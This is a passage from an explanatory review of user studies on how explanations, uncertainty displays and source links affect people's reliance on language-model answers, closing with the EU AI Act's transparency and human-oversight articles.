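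In this experiment, the phrases had no connection to the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose phrases reflect its confidence, by keeping only the trials in which the phrase happened to match the model's probability. In these trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and had a higher AUROC.

However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. With GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. Across both models, participants gave the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which one is right, and participants had only the model's response and their own knowledge to go on. The warning would be more useful to someone who can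 look up the answer or ask an expert.

### Following the model more often

Mishra and colleagues tested explanations on a task where ordinary experience helps. They had 240 people use photographs and a list of specifications to judge whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that exactly 75% of its verdicts were right. Some participants also saw the model's verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, and some saw written explanations.

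| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised final accuracy by about 3 percentage points, which was statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned. The smaller gain from separate verdicts could be due to chance. But every group did worse than the model alone. The groups that saw more followed the model more often, which raises accuracy when the model is usually right, and they were no better at telling good advice from bad. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right only 40% of the time, accuracy would fall from 53% for the group in the first row to 52% for the group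 in the last.

The separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed. Participants then followed the overall verdict more often, although the researchers had made sure that agreement did not indicate a better verdict. This isn't necessarily unreasonable, because agreement between two sources of evidence probably is a good sign in many real systems. It is more worrying that visible disagreement did not change decisions.

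The separate verdicts also weren't attributions. They came from separate runs of GPT-5.1, so a verdict based on the photographs doesn't show how much the photographs influenced the overall verdict.

### Numbers, phrases and highlighted words

A system can display uncertainty for a whole answer or for parts of it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three displays in a study of 192 people who had no medical occupation. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared responses from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the response, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. All participants could follow links or search the web.

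| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighted words raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, though one might expect a warning to lower it. Perhaps a few red words make the rest of the response look safe. The single score and the scores for each step made people less sure of their own answers but did not change how often they agreed with the model.

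The diagram also reduced checking. Participants who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no uncertainty. With the diagram, participants searched more often when the model was wrong (34% of questions) than when it was right (16%). The diagram may therefore have saved them some unnecessary searches, but it didn't help them answer more questions correctly.

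The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also used different kinds of uncertainty estimates. The highlighting was based on token probabilities, while the other two displays used confidence scores that the model generated as text, which are often too high. A better estimate shown in the same way might have had a different effect.

Small changes in wording also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. The first person may make the uncertainty harder to overlook, but it helps only if the model's expressed uncertainty predicts its errors well.

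Conformal prediction sets are another way to show uncertainty. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* reports that people are more accurate when the sets are smaller. The sets tend to be larger for groups of people on whom the model is less accurate, so decisions about those groups benefit less. Giving every group the same coverage guarantee can make this worse, because it enlarges the sets for groups that the ordinary sets covered too rarely. The paper also warns that explaining a prediction without showing its uncertainty can create false confidence.

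Highlighting the part of a question that causes the uncertainty should be more useful than highlighting doubtful words in the answer, because the user can rewrite an ambiguous phrase. But Lee and colleagues have so far tested ShaQ's phrase scores only on simulated users.

### When an answer is cheap to check

An explanation can expose a wrong answer if checking the explanation takes less effort than working out the answer unaided. If a model says that a photograph shows noodles and highlights part of a dish, anyone can check by looking there. A highlighted patch on an X-ray is much harder to judge. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance on a model depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they had an explanation.

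In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with links to sources. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with the help of prepared responses, half of which were wrong. The responses came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column of the table averages accuracy over right and wrong responses.

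| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it for wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers used only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so a false answer often matched what participants already believed.

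Participants opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases, so the benefit seems to have come partly from this minority of careful checks and partly from the mere presence of links. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected answers that conflicted with the sources, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no sources. Judging an answer by whether it has sources is risky because a model can attach irrelevant or invented links to a wrong answer, although all the sources in this study were real and relevant. Checking also took time. For wrong answers without an explanation, adding sources increased the average time from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes.

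Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one response claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the comparison rests on very few questions. The result still fits the argument about the effort of checking, since dividing two numbers on the screen is easier than looking them up.

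*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied more on an AI system tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence. This is only a correlation, and people may have turned to the evidence because they already distrusted the system. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

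### Do a model's stated reasons match its attributions?

Users of language models rarely see an attribution. They mostly see the reasons the model writes next to its answer. Kim and colleagues point out that these reasons describe why the answer is supposed to be right, not necessarily how the model arrived at it. That may be enough for someone checking a fact, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model used a shortcut.

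*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* compares a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with its explanations of them. It attributes each answer to the words of the prompt, then has the model write five explanations and attributes each of them to the same words. It measures agreement as the rank correlation between the answer's scores and each explanation's scores. For Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, this correlation averaged 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a version of Integrated Gradients, depending on the model and question set.

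Explanations of the same answer could differ a lot. On one set of common-sense questions, the larger model's best explanations had an average correlation of 0.32 with LIME, and its worst averaged 0.05. In one example, the smaller model chose "windy" in a question about sails. Its best explanation was that wind fills the sails, while its worst was mostly about calm seas.

A low correlation shows that different words influenced the answer and the writing of the explanation. The stated reasons could still be true, because the method doesn't check whether they led to the answer. A high correlation also doesn't indicate that the answer is right. On the common-sense questions, the larger model's average correlation using LIME was 0.186 for right answers and 0.182 for wrong ones.

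Readers probably can't see the problem themselves. Three people rated 80 explanations for plausibility, and the original models averaged 2.92 out of 3 despite the low correlations.

The researchers also trained the models to prefer explanations with a higher correlation. For the larger model on the common-sense questions, this raised the average correlation measured with LIME from 0.18 to 0.21. But gains with one attribution method mostly disappeared when the researchers measured them with another. LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the same explanation best out of five about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Anyone who claims that a model's reasons match its computation therefore has to specify which attribution method is the reference. The paper does not establish whether a closer match would help users decide when to trust an answer.

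### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. When a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the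 system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of the three articles prescribes an attribution method, and a heatmap alone would be weak support for Article 14 because heatmaps did little to help clinicians resist a biased model.
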